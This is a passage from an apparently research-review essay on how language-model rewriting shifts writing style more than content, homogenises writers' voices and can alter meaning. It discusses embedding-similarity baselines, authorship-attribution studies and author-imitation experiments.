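| GLM-130B | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.891 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.839 |
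| BLOOM | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.901 |

Style similarity to the original is lower than content similarity in three rows, higher in three and equal in one. The average is slightly lower for style, at 0.969 against 0.973, but without the GLM-130B text it is higher, at 0.981 against 0.977. These are only seven texts from a formal kind of writing, so they don't contradict the averages for the whole experiment. But a reader comparing the two columns could not see that style moved more.

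Tripto and colleagues also plotted the average position of each source's Reddit arguments before and after rewriting. The style averages moved towards ChatGPT's, while the content averages stayed where they were. This is weaker evidence than it looks that content moves less than style. If one rewrite loses a date, another a name and a third a reason, each text moves in a different direction and the average position hardly changes. The style averages move because ChatGPT shifts every text's style in the same direction.

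### Why cosine ranges differ

Trained models place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even the embeddings of unrelated texts point in similar directions and get high similarity scores. The width of the cone depends on the model. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would score close to 0. With the 1,536 numbers in an ada-002 embedding, they would typically score within about 0.03 of it.

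Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the effect in six widely used semantic models, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings of 0.81 to 0.86. But a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one model and 0.19 with another. People rated about a quarter of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% for one model and 84.5% for another.

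If six models with the same purpose give such different results, we have no reason to expect a semantic embedding to agree with a list of punctuation and function-word counts. Cosines between lists of counts tend to be high unless the researcher standardises the rates. Unstandardised rates can't be negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0, and a few common features dominate it. Text A in the Delta example used "the" 64 times, "of" 25 times and "just" 4 times per 1,000 words. If a paraphraser deleted every "just", its rate would fall by four standard deviations, a large change in style, but the cosine between the old and new lists would be 0.998.

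Something similar may explain why the style scores in the table are so high. ChatGPT's rewrite of the human abstract has a style similarity of 0.983 both to the original and to an abstract by another author, so this score doesn't show that the original writer's style survived.

### A floor for ada-002

To interpret a cosine, we need to know what unrelated texts score. For ada-002, the published evidence is mostly informal. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002’s embedding*, a user reported a score of 0.75 for "I need to solve the problem with money" and "Anything you would like to share?". A small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave the same pair 0.03. Another developer embedded 80,000 short texts and searched for the ones least like a randomly chosen text. The lowest scores were about 0.7.

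Other pairs from the thread scored within a narrow range, whether or not their meanings were related. "Dog" and "intergalactic penal colony" scored 0.72, "cat" and "quantum" 0.81, and "Star Wars" and "space opera" 0.89. The lowest score anyone posted was 0.68, for a string of gibberish and the letter "z".

A poster in a second thread, *Embedding Results Scale Seems Off*, also reports that scores range from 0.7 to 1, and stretches them to fill the full scale before using them. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* compares five words, including "apple", "Facebook" and "Jamaica". Their average similarity was about 0.85 with ada-002 and about 0.43 with the two OpenAI models that replaced it.

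These figures measure slightly different things. The 0.7 is close to the lowest score ada-002 gives any pair of texts, but a floor should be the typical score for unrelated texts, which must be higher. The scores for the five words are probably a poor guide to scores for paragraphs, and some of the words are related. A floor between 0.70 and 0.85 is a reasonable guess. *The Chronicles of RAG* (2024) reports that ada-002's scores for matching questions and passages overlap significantly with its scores for mismatched ones, so no single cut-off separates the two.

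A better method is to take random pairs from the same collection as the texts under study. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Distributions of Telecom Adapted Sentence Embeddings for Document Retrieval*, did this with telecom standards, comparing each question with a randomly chosen sentence. Even unrelated telecom sentences share vocabulary and register, so a floor based on random web text would be too low.

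### The share of the range lost

With a floor and a ceiling, we can put both similarities on a common scale:

share of range lost = (ceiling − observed) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score for unrelated texts, and the ceiling is the score for texts that match as well as can be expected. For style, the floor could be the average score for pairs of texts by different authors, and the ceiling could be the average for pairs of unparaphrased texts by the same author. For content, the floor could come from texts on different subjects, and the ceiling from paraphrases that careful readers judged faithful.

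In an invented example, a rewrite has a style similarity of 0.95 to its original and a content similarity of 0.96, so style and content seem to have changed by almost the same amount.

| | Observed | Floor | Ceiling | Share of range lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.03/0.04 = 75% |
| Content | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.02/0.26 = 8% |

The rewrite's style score has fallen three-quarters of the way to its floor, while its content score has fallen less than a tenth of the way. With different floors, the same two scores could show that content changed more than style.

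The calculated loss is only as reliable as its end points, especially when the range between them is narrow. If the style floor were 0.93 instead of 0.94, the style loss would be 60% instead of 75%. The content loss is less sensitive, staying between 7% and 15% for any floor between 0.70 and 0.85.

For classification, the floor is easy to find because it is the score expected from guessing, here 0.14. BERT's score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after ChatGPT's first rewrite, which is a 57% loss measured from zero but a 70% loss measured from that floor.

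We can roughly estimate the loss of content from the scores in the printed abstracts. The six rewrites of texts that ChatGPT hadn't written have an average content similarity of 0.971 to their originals. On a scale from a floor of 0.70 to a ceiling of 1, they lost about 10% of the range. If the floor is instead their average similarity to ChatGPT's text from the same opening, which is 0.89, they lost about 26%. The higher floor is better for judging whether the claims survived, because it tests whether a rewrite is still closer to its own source than to another text on the same subject. The lower floor tests only whether the rewrite is still about the right subject.

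The style scores can't be converted in the same way, because we would need the style similarity between originals from different sources. The printed examples compare ChatGPT's text only with the rewrites, whose style had already become more like ChatGPT's.

The formula also assumes that equal differences in cosine are equal differences in similarity, but Tacheny's results suggest they are not. In the most compressed models, nearly the whole range of human ratings falls between cosines of about 0.8 and 1. Tacheny corrects for this by fitting a curve for each model that converts cosines into human ratings without reversing the order of any two pairs. When every pair that scored at least 0.8 was accepted, 29% to 73% of acceptances were correct before the correction, depending on the model, and 79% to 86% were correct after it.

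This works for meaning because Tacheny had 5,749 rated pairs to fit the curves. A style version would need people to rate the stylistic similarity of thousands of pairs. Even then, both scales would depend on the raters' instructions, since Tacheny's calibrated scores stopped matching human ratings on two datasets rated under different instructions. A style rating of 0.5 and a content rating of 0.5 would still not mean that style and content had changed by the same amount.

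Finally, neither measure fully separates style from content. The *PTEB* tests suggested that new wording can itself lower a content score, which exaggerates the loss of content, though longer texts seem to be less affected. But a wrong month or a missing "not" barely lowers the score, so some of the loss is missed. On the style side, LIWC counts some words that depend on subject. This probably matters less, because in Tripto and colleagues' tests, dropping LIWC altogether lowered the style model's F1 by less than 5% on every dataset.

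### Comparing ranks

Retrieval avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the scores. It tests whether a paraphrase can still be matched to its source by content and to its author by style.

1. Compare each rewrite with a large pool of originals using a semantic embedding, and record how often its own source ranks first.
2. Compare each rewrite with other texts by many writers using a style measure, and record how often its own author ranks first. The pool must leave out the source itself, so that shared content gives no help.
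3. Run both searches with the unrewritten texts as well, and compare how far each success rate falls towards the level of guessing.

Squeezing cosine scores into a narrow band doesn't affect the results, because a model can still put the scores in the right order. In a study by Roychowdhury and colleagues, the model llm-embedder gave a narrow band of scores even to random pairs. It found the right sentence for 70% of questions, compared with 67% for a model with a much wider range, a difference well within the margin of error.

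For the content half of the test, Adeola used DiSC, a collection of texts that exist in several styles, and searched for the nearest neighbours of each version. With the untrained model, 98.84% of the top results came from the same source text. The same small model ranked the altered near-copy above the faithful rewrite in almost every FOF-Bench triplet. These results are consistent because, in a pool of texts about different things, the gist is enough to match a rewrite to its source. Such a search would also match near-copy B to the resident's complaint, even though B gives the wrong month.

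Raw cosines can be misleading on their own. Retraining Adeola's model raised the average similarity between versions of the same text from 0.79 to 0.96, but it also moved unrelated texts closer together, and the share of correct search results fell to 88.36%.

The best evidence on style is the 2023 experiment with LUAR, in which paraphrasing the queries cut the model's retrieval score by more than half on all three collections. The experiment used different texts and a different paraphraser from Adeola's, and LUAR had a harder task to begin with. Still, the content search succeeded almost every time after rewriting, while the author search lost most of its score. That large contrast supports the claim that style moves more than content better than any comparison of two cosines does.

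The last two columns of the abstracts table can be used as a small retrieval test of whether each rewrite is closer to its original or to ChatGPT's own text. After one round of rewriting, all six rewrites of texts from other sources were closer to their original in content. In style, four were closer to ChatGPT's text and two were equally close to both. After a second round, all six were closer to their original in content and to ChatGPT's text in style.

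The claim predicts exactly this pattern, which requires no floor or ceiling. But some of the margins are as small as 0.001, and some of the originals may already have been as close to ChatGPT's style as to their own rewrites. Rankings within each scale for the thousands of other texts in the experiment, including the originals' similarity to ChatGPT's texts, would be much better evidence.

Paraphrasing seems to change style more than content, if content means the gist. The same evidence doesn't show that it preserves individual facts, because neither ada-002 nor a search through unrelated texts tests for this properly.

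### Why the first rewrite matters most

When a text is repeatedly paraphrased, its style moves sharply away from the source once and then nearly stops changing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had eight LLMs, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row.

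The models soon began to alternate between two versions. One sentence described how the filibuster stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round of paraphrasing, it described a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority". In the eighth round, this became a "protection" against "overpowering the minority", and in the ninth it changed back. With GPT-4o, turning one version into the version two rounds later would require editing only 19% of the characters on average. Changing the instructions at random or switching between four models didn't stop the alternation.

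The cycle did not include the original wording. The researchers measured how easily a model could predict each version from the next one. The human original was hard to predict from the first paraphrase, but after a few rounds, predicting the previous version was nearly as easy as predicting the next. They also observed that the models mostly swapped synonyms after the first round. So the first rewrite replaces the human phrasing with something an LLM would write, and later ones mostly keep that phrasing, which would explain the flat F1 scores after ChatGPT's first round.

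Content followed a similar course by their measure, the cosine between each paraphrase and the original, which dropped in the first round and then mostly levelled off. The printed examples suggest that some of this drop reflected real errors. One original paragraph says that goods "originally made all over the world are made right here" in Australia. The first paraphrase says only that they are "available" there, which changes a claim about where goods are made into one about where they can be bought. The original also calls Australia "the best country in the world", which becomes "one of the finest places" by the third round. Small changes like these can accumulate over many rounds while the similarity score stays almost level.

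### Five rounds of rewriting scientific ideas

In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) test whether a classifier can still tell human ideas from LLM ideas after several rewrites. They took 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had LLMs extract the research problem from each and propose their own solutions. LLMs then summarised both the human and the machine solutions in three paragraphs. Four more stages of rewriting followed, each with a general, a simplified, a brief and a technical version. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each human idea went through the same model as its machine counterpart.

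Guessing would be right half the time. The best classifier's F1 score, out of 100, was 92.3 after the first stage and fell to 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2 over the next four. Across all the classifiers and both training methods, the score fell by an average of 25.4 points from the first stage to the fifth. The decline is more gradual than in the Ship of Theseus experiment, but the first stage here was already an LLM's summary, so if the first rewrite removes most of the style, much of it was gone before the first measurement.

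Shahriar and colleagues argue that an idea keeps its identity however often someone rewords it, so a falling score must mean that the classifiers relied on surface features. But the score could also have fallen because the paraphrases gradually lost the ideas. The researchers told the model in all four sets of instructions to leave out earlier work and results, and in three of them to extract only the main idea. In one, they asked for a version short enough for someone with "an extremely short time" at a conference. They also told the model not to change any ideas, but they checked only about 1% of the output by hand.

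The simplified version for non-experts was the hardest to classify, at about 3 points below the average. Removing technical terms changes both style and detail, so either could explain this result. The words "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" pointed to an LLM, but they may reflect the kinds of methods the model proposes as well as how it words them. The study is good evidence that repeated rewriting hides where a text came from, but it doesn't show whether style or content accounts for more of the loss.

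### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full Ship of Theseus comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, but studies from 2026 cover style and content separately. For style, van Nuenen could seldom match an LLM's rewrite to its source story using Delta. For content, people in Jangra and de Wynter's study gave most of the LLM rewrites in four languages the top rating.

These results agree in direction with the 2023 experiment, although the texts and instructions were different. Van Nuenen's search also worked much better on GPT-5.4's rewrites than on Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which suggests that the size of the style change depends heavily on the model. The 57% loss was measured for one model, ChatGPT, in 2023, so it is a poor estimate of what a current model would do to the same text.

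## How language models change a writer's style when they rewrite

When a language model rewrites texts by many people, each text can move away from its author's usual style, and the texts can become more alike. Either can happen without the other, so researchers measure them separately. They measure movement away from an author's style by the distance between the rewrite and either the original or the author's other writing. They measure similarity among the texts by the variance in style across writers.

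Suppose three people use 4, 8 and 12 commas in texts of the same length. If a model adds five commas to every text, the counts become 9, 13 and 17, and the writers differ as much as before. If the model instead moves each count halfway towards 13, its own usual number, the counts become 8.5, 10.5 and 12.5. The average change is half as large, but the variance falls by three-quarters.

The halfway case is an example of a simple mixing rule. If a writer's rate for some feature is x and the model's own rate is q, the rewrite has the rate

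x′ = (1 − λ)x + λq

where λ runs from 0 (the model leaves the text alone) to 1 (the model replaces the writer's habit with its own). If λ is the same for everyone, the variance across writers shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)². Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, apply a similar rule to writers who keep working with an LLM. They use Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each author is from the model, how far the authors are from one another and, where each author has a personalised model, how far those models are from one another. In their equations, diversity disappears if everyone conforms fully to one shared model, but some survives if the writers hold on to different preferences. Their results come from mathematics and simulations, so it takes experiments to find out how strongly real models pull.

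### How far a rewrite moves a text

Van Nuenen measured 13 features of 300 personal stories before and after three language models rewrote them. The basic instruction was to improve the story while preserving its meaning. The average change per feature was 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each feature moved in the same direction with all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words became 8.5% longer. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to "rewrite" the story instead of improve it made almost no difference.

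Van Nuenen also checked the content and found that the rewrites clearly kept the gist. Their average cosine similarities to the originals were 0.84 to 0.90. Unlike most researchers, Van Nuenen also reported a baseline, which was 0.22 for random pairs of stories. The rewrites lost between 13% and 21% of the range between that baseline and the maximum of 1.

Researchers can also measure the distance by testing whether a program still recognises the author. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, used the authorship embedding LUAR to identify who wrote new messages, based on a profile of each author's original writing. Among 50 bloggers, it picked the right one 81.5% of the time, but only 15% of the time after an LLM had rewritten the messages for clarity and professionalism. For 20 users of workplace email, accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. For 25 journalists it hardly changed, because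 each covered a fixed subject that LUAR could still recognise.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused losses of 58.5 and 60.5 percentage points on the blogs, similar to the loss from the main rewriting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The loss is therefore probably not just a result of Qwen2.5-1.5B garbling the texts because it is so small by current standards. LUAR's loss was only 15 points with a grammar corrector that doesn't generate new text, so correcting mistakes explains little of the loss from rewriting.

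Malik and Awan also pooled several messages by the same person. With eight original messages, LUAR identified all 20 bloggers. With rewritten messages, accuracy levelled off at around 50%, and they conclude that pooling does not recover the lost identity. That seems too strong, since guessing among 20 people would be right 5% of the time. The rewritten messages still kept much of the author's style or favourite subjects.

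### Whether different writers' texts converge

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) studied convergence on a much larger scale. Its three studies cover over 880,000 texts, but about 780,000 of those are from an analysis of trends over time. The rewriting experiment on convergence used 2,000 texts written before ChatGPT, half of them computer science abstracts and half Reddit stories.

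GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote each text under several neutral instructions. The researchers gave every text a score for "writing complexity", which is the average of five features. Four are measures of vocabulary, such as the proportion of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. The table gives the change in the variance of this score for the two main instructions, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

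| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Use the best syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Use the best syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Use the best syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues give the range of significant reductions as 21% to 50%, although the smallest one in the table is 18%. Under the mixing rule, a 21% reduction would correspond to moving every text 11% of the way towards a common norm, and a 50% reduction to moving every text 29% of the way.

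Convergence is the usual result. The exception is Llama 3's grammar rewrite of the abstracts, where the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. This rise narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in the main test (p = 0.066), but the confidence interval excludes "no change", so the rise is reliable by the researchers' own criterion.

The score also omits punctuation, contractions and tone, and some of its vocabulary measures depend on text length. If a model shortens long texts and lengthens short ones, the variance could fall for that reason alone.

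Newer models show the same tendency on a wider set of features. In van Nuenen's stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 45 out of 58 features (78%), with a median reduction of 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the variance of 74% of the features and GPT-5.4 of 60%. Claude's overall effect was modest, with the average distance of a story from the centre of the group falling by 9%. Contractions, for example, became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal, so the two kinds of story became more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that edited essays also shift in a common direction whichever LLM does the editing, and end up in a region of the embedding space where no human essay had been.

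Sourati and colleagues report that content survived the rewriting, because 87% of the cosine similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But they used the embedding model ada-002 and didn't score any unrelated pairs, arguing that each original is its own baseline. If unrelated texts score somewhere between 0.70 and 0.85 on ada-002, a rewrite that scores 0.95 has moved 17% to 33% of the way from identical to unrelated. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. This suggests that the rewrites kept the gist, but 20 pairs are too few to show how often a model changes a detail.

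### Trends since ChatGPT

The experiment can't show whether writing outside it has become more uniform, because a model rewrote every text in the experiment, whereas people normally choose when to use an LLM and how much of its output to keep. To test for that change, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of the complexity score from 2018 onward in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news articles from the site Patch.

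After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downwards more steeply than before in all three collections, though the change was only just significant in the news articles. In the abstracts, the variance had already been falling for years. The news articles also showed a large immediate drop at the release. ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused that drop, because few reporters can have used it in its first weeks, so something else may have changed at Patch.

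The researchers also ran an AI detector on the texts and tested whether the share it flagged helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit result is fragile because its test uses values from the previous 20 months and fits about 41 coefficients to about 62 usable months of data, so it could easily pick up chance patterns. Even a reliable prediction wouldn't prove that LLMs caused the change, since the people who post and the subjects they write about also change. The trends are consistent with the experiment, but the experiment is much better evidence that rewriting reduces variance.

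### Clues about the writer

Writing style gives clues to a writer's traits as well as their identity. Older and younger people write differently on average, for example, and so do extraverts and introverts. Sourati and colleagues tested how well classifiers could predict such traits from speeches in the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts. They trained the classifiers on original texts, then tested them on both the original and LLM-rewritten versions of texts the classifiers hadn't seen.

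The last column of the table shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Trait | F1 from guessing | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
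| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The researchers put the average loss in the classifiers' scores at about 0.06 and note that all six scores stayed above the level of guessing. But the classifiers weren't very good to begin with, so the loss removed between a third and half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

Some of the information that seems lost may still be in the rewrites. In the comma example, a classifier might learn from the originals that anyone who uses fewer than six commas is the first writer. That rule fails when the model raises the counts to 8.5, 10.5 and 12.5, even though the writers stay in the same order. A classifier trained on rewrites could learn a new rule. Sourati and colleagues didn't train one, so their figures show how much worse existing tools perform when people start using LLMs, but give only an upper limit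 on how much information the rewriting removes.

The errors also followed a pattern. On rewritten text, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older, male and a Democrat, with stronger moral concerns, less empathy, more openness and agreeableness, and less extraversion. The shifts towards Democrats and older people were the largest, at 1.35 and 1.09 standard deviations. However, the data for age, gender and party came entirely from congressional speeches, which go back to the 1870s. An LLM that modernises an old speech could make it resemble speeches by groups that were more common in recent decades, so these results don't establish that LLMs make writers in general sound older or more like Democrats.

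The third study measures more directly what information remains, because it recalculates the links between words and traits in the rewritten texts. In the original speeches, women in Congress used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations. In the rewrites, the difference fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Other links did not weaken. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words, for example, was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

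Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting selectively erases some cues, but a few of the cues they count as erased barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055. It counts as lost only because it went from just inside the significance threshold to just outside it. Nearly all the original correlations they describe were also tiny, so the classifiers probably relied on many weak cues at once. The third study doesn't show how much of that combined signal survived.

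Signs of a writer's native language fade as well. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that these signs weakened more when an LLM rewrote research abstracts than they did between abstracts written before LLMs appeared and those written since. The paper treats this result as an upper bound on the effect in practice, because authors use LLMs selectively or not at all.

### People who edit a model's draft

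In all these experiments, the model produced the final text, but in an April 2026 study by Baumler and colleagues, writers edited the model's drafts. Each of the 81 participants chose six writing tasks for which personal style mattered to them. They did two alone. For the other four, they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it until it sounded like them.

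The researchers compared the texts with LUAR and report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own unassisted writing (g = 0.55) and away from LLM text (g = −0.41). The drafts moved more towards the editor's own style than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't just making them sound more human. Some replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" or "assistance" with "help". Others switched to British spelling, and even the typos they introduced made the drafts more like their own writing.

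But the edited texts were still much closer to LLM text than to the participants' unassisted writing (g = −1.43). They were also more alike than texts different participants wrote alone (g = 1.42). Baumler and colleagues found that a typical edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than its own editor's unassisted writing. People's edits added individual touches but left in place features that all the drafts shared.

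The participants rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01), and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. They may have overlooked the LLM's habits, or LUAR may measure features that people don't consider part of their voice, in which case their ratings weren't wrong.

The comparison may also have underestimated how well the edited texts captured personal style, as Baumler and colleagues acknowledge. Each person's style was represented by only two unassisted texts, which could be as short as 150 characters and were always written for different tasks from the edited ones. Someone who writes a tender eulogy and a brisk complaint would look inconsistent even without an LLM's help. The study did not ask the participants' friends what they thought, which would be useful to know.

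### Asking a model to keep a voice

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the writer's voice. When Van Nuenen tried this with the three models from early 2026, the average change per feature fell 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. GPT-5.4 changed the originals least, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

The instruction cut the increase in word length by about 55% and almost stopped the loss of contractions, but it reduced the changes in first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that models can more easily avoid adding flourishes than keep what they normally remove. The result for function words matters most for recognising authors. Malik and Awan's instruction to preserve the author's voice had a similarly limited effect, and LUAR still lost most of its ability to recognise the writers.

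### Giving a model samples to imitate

A writer could also show the model some earlier work. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 authors and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote a full text from a summary of a real one and five samples of the author's writing. Four of the models, including those two, also did the task without samples. A classifier trained on the authors' real texts then picked out the five most likely authors of each generated text. The table shows how often the right author was among the five when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the text.

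| Genre | Real texts | Imitations without samples | Imitations with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Email | 79.8% | 28.9% | 59.6% |
| Forum posts | 89.7% | 19.1% | 35.6% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 19.6% | 44.3% |

The samples made imitations easier to attribute to the right author in every genre, but imitated blogs and forum posts were still attributed correctly far less often than real ones. The news results are a poor measure of style, since the classifier identified 88% of the journalists even from articles by a model that was given none of their writing, presumably because the summaries revealed which subjects they covered. Using ten samples instead of two made hardly any difference. Imitations were harder to attribute correctly when the samples were on the same topic as the new text, perhaps because similar samples show a narrower range of a person's habits.

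Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran a stricter test on six models that were current in January 2026. They chose the 100 most consistent writers from a large collection of Amazon reviews, gave each model three reviews by one of them, and asked it to review a different kind of product in the same style. They measured cosine distance with LUAR. They used the average distance between two real reviews by the same person (0.197) as the floor and the average between two by different people (0.371) as the ceiling. They counted an imitation as successful if it was within 0.265 of the author's real reviews.

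Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.449 from their targets, so a review by a randomly chosen stranger would usually have been closer. Detailed advice about which features to copy slightly improved the results for some models and made Grok's clearly worse.

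Gemini's success came largely from copying. Under the simpler instruction, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared two sets of real reviews by the same people, they found only 58 exact matches. The more detailed instruction told the models not to copy, but Gemini still produced 690 exact matches. Copied sentences are already in the author's style, so a style score alone can't distinguish imitation from copying.

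Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, found the same problem when small models had to rewrite a text in someone else's style. Given a simple instruction and a sample of that style, Llama 3.2 3B reached a style similarity of 0.85 on Reddit posts, but it mostly reproduced the sample. Its output averaged 23 times the length of the text it was supposed to rewrite, and its content similarity to that text was only 0.29.

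Tran and colleagues got better results by changing the model's internal state while it wrote. They had a model rewrite the sample with the opposite tone, perspective or structure, recorded how its internal state differed between the two versions, and then shifted that state towards the sample's style during the rewrite. With Qwen3-4B, content similarity rose to 0.82 and copying nearly disappeared. Style similarity was 0.67, only slightly higher than the 0.63 to 0.66 that other methods that avoided copying scored on the same posts. Without a floor and a ceiling for the score, it's hard to tell how much of a person's style 0.67 represents.

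Training a model on one person's writing may work better than showing it a few samples. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), small add-ons trained for individual users moved AI-edited paragraphs from scientific papers measurably back towards the user's own style. Five LLM judges rated the results as 22% less AI-like on average. Scientific prose leaves less room for personal style than blogs do, so this doesn't show that the method would work on blogs, where prompting has failed most clearly.

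### What remains open about newer models

The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones. General ability doesn't seem to be a good guide to how well a model preserves a writer's voice. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were competing models of the same generation, yet Gemini changed the stories more than twice as much under the same instruction. The gap might reflect how their developers trained them to write, in which case a stronger successor could preserve a voice better or worse.

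The prompting experiments also gave the models few writing samples, at most ten in Wang and colleagues' tests and three in Gupta and Ishihara's. Many people have years of email that a current model could read. Results did not improve between two and ten samples, which is discouraging, but that finding comes from models of the GPT-4o generation. It is still unknown whether a newer model with hundreds of samples could rewrite a blog post so that its author remains recognisable, without copying old sentences or altering the content.

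## When rewording changes the meaning

A rewrite can read well but change the writer's meaning. Suppose the council's surveyor writes, "The March survey found that the crack had probably widened in two of the arches." Each version below is fluent but changes the content in a different way.

- Changed fact: "The March survey found that the crack had probably widened in three of the arches."
- Dropped qualification: "The March survey found that the crack had widened in two of the arches."
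- Weaker claim: "The March survey raised the possibility that the crack had widened in two of the arches."
- Wider scope: "Survey results show that the arches are cracking."

The change of tense in the last version is easy to miss. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) points out that a result stated in the past tense refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to the present day.

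A rewrite can also lose the writer's point of view. Rewrite A's "It is unclear why" drops the exasperation of "Honestly, I can't see why" and turns one resident's bafflement into a general claim. A stylometric program would record the lost "I", but losing it also changes who is vouching for the claim. The "I" matters less in "As I said, the bridge is shut", because a driver gets the same information from "The bridge is shut".

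### Essays about money and happiness

In March 2026, Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues argued in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that LLMs consistently alter the intended meaning of human writing. In their first experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A randomly chosen 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model generate none of their text or less than 40% of it, and the other 27 were heavy users.

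GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than in the control group, so if 40% of the control essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

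The researchers randomised access to the model, but the participants decided how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays anyway. The questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, not about money, so there is no record of what anyone believed beforehand. The reported test compares only the heavy users with the control group. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would have kept the benefit of randomisation.

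Some of the neutrality also came from the users. One user, whose essay the paper presents as neutral, had asked for an introduction arguing that money is needed for basic needs but "true happiness cannot be solved with just money", and the model wrote it. This experiment provides little evidence about rewording, because someone who asks for a new paragraph hasn't given the model a text to paraphrase.

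### Essays about self-driving cars

The second experiment used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five different instructions, with and without the expert's feedback, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

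The models changed the wording far more than the students did. The change in vocabulary, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was around 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' revisions and averaged 0.57 to 0.62 for the models' "minimal" edits with feedback. Those edits also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students usually changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%. When given a general instruction to revise, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

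The instruction for the "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." The paper describes this as a request for only the necessary corrections, but a model that replaced most of the wording still followed it. Two of the other instructions asked the model to finish or expand the essay, which requires new content. Only "Revise this essay for grammar" implied that the argument should stay the same.

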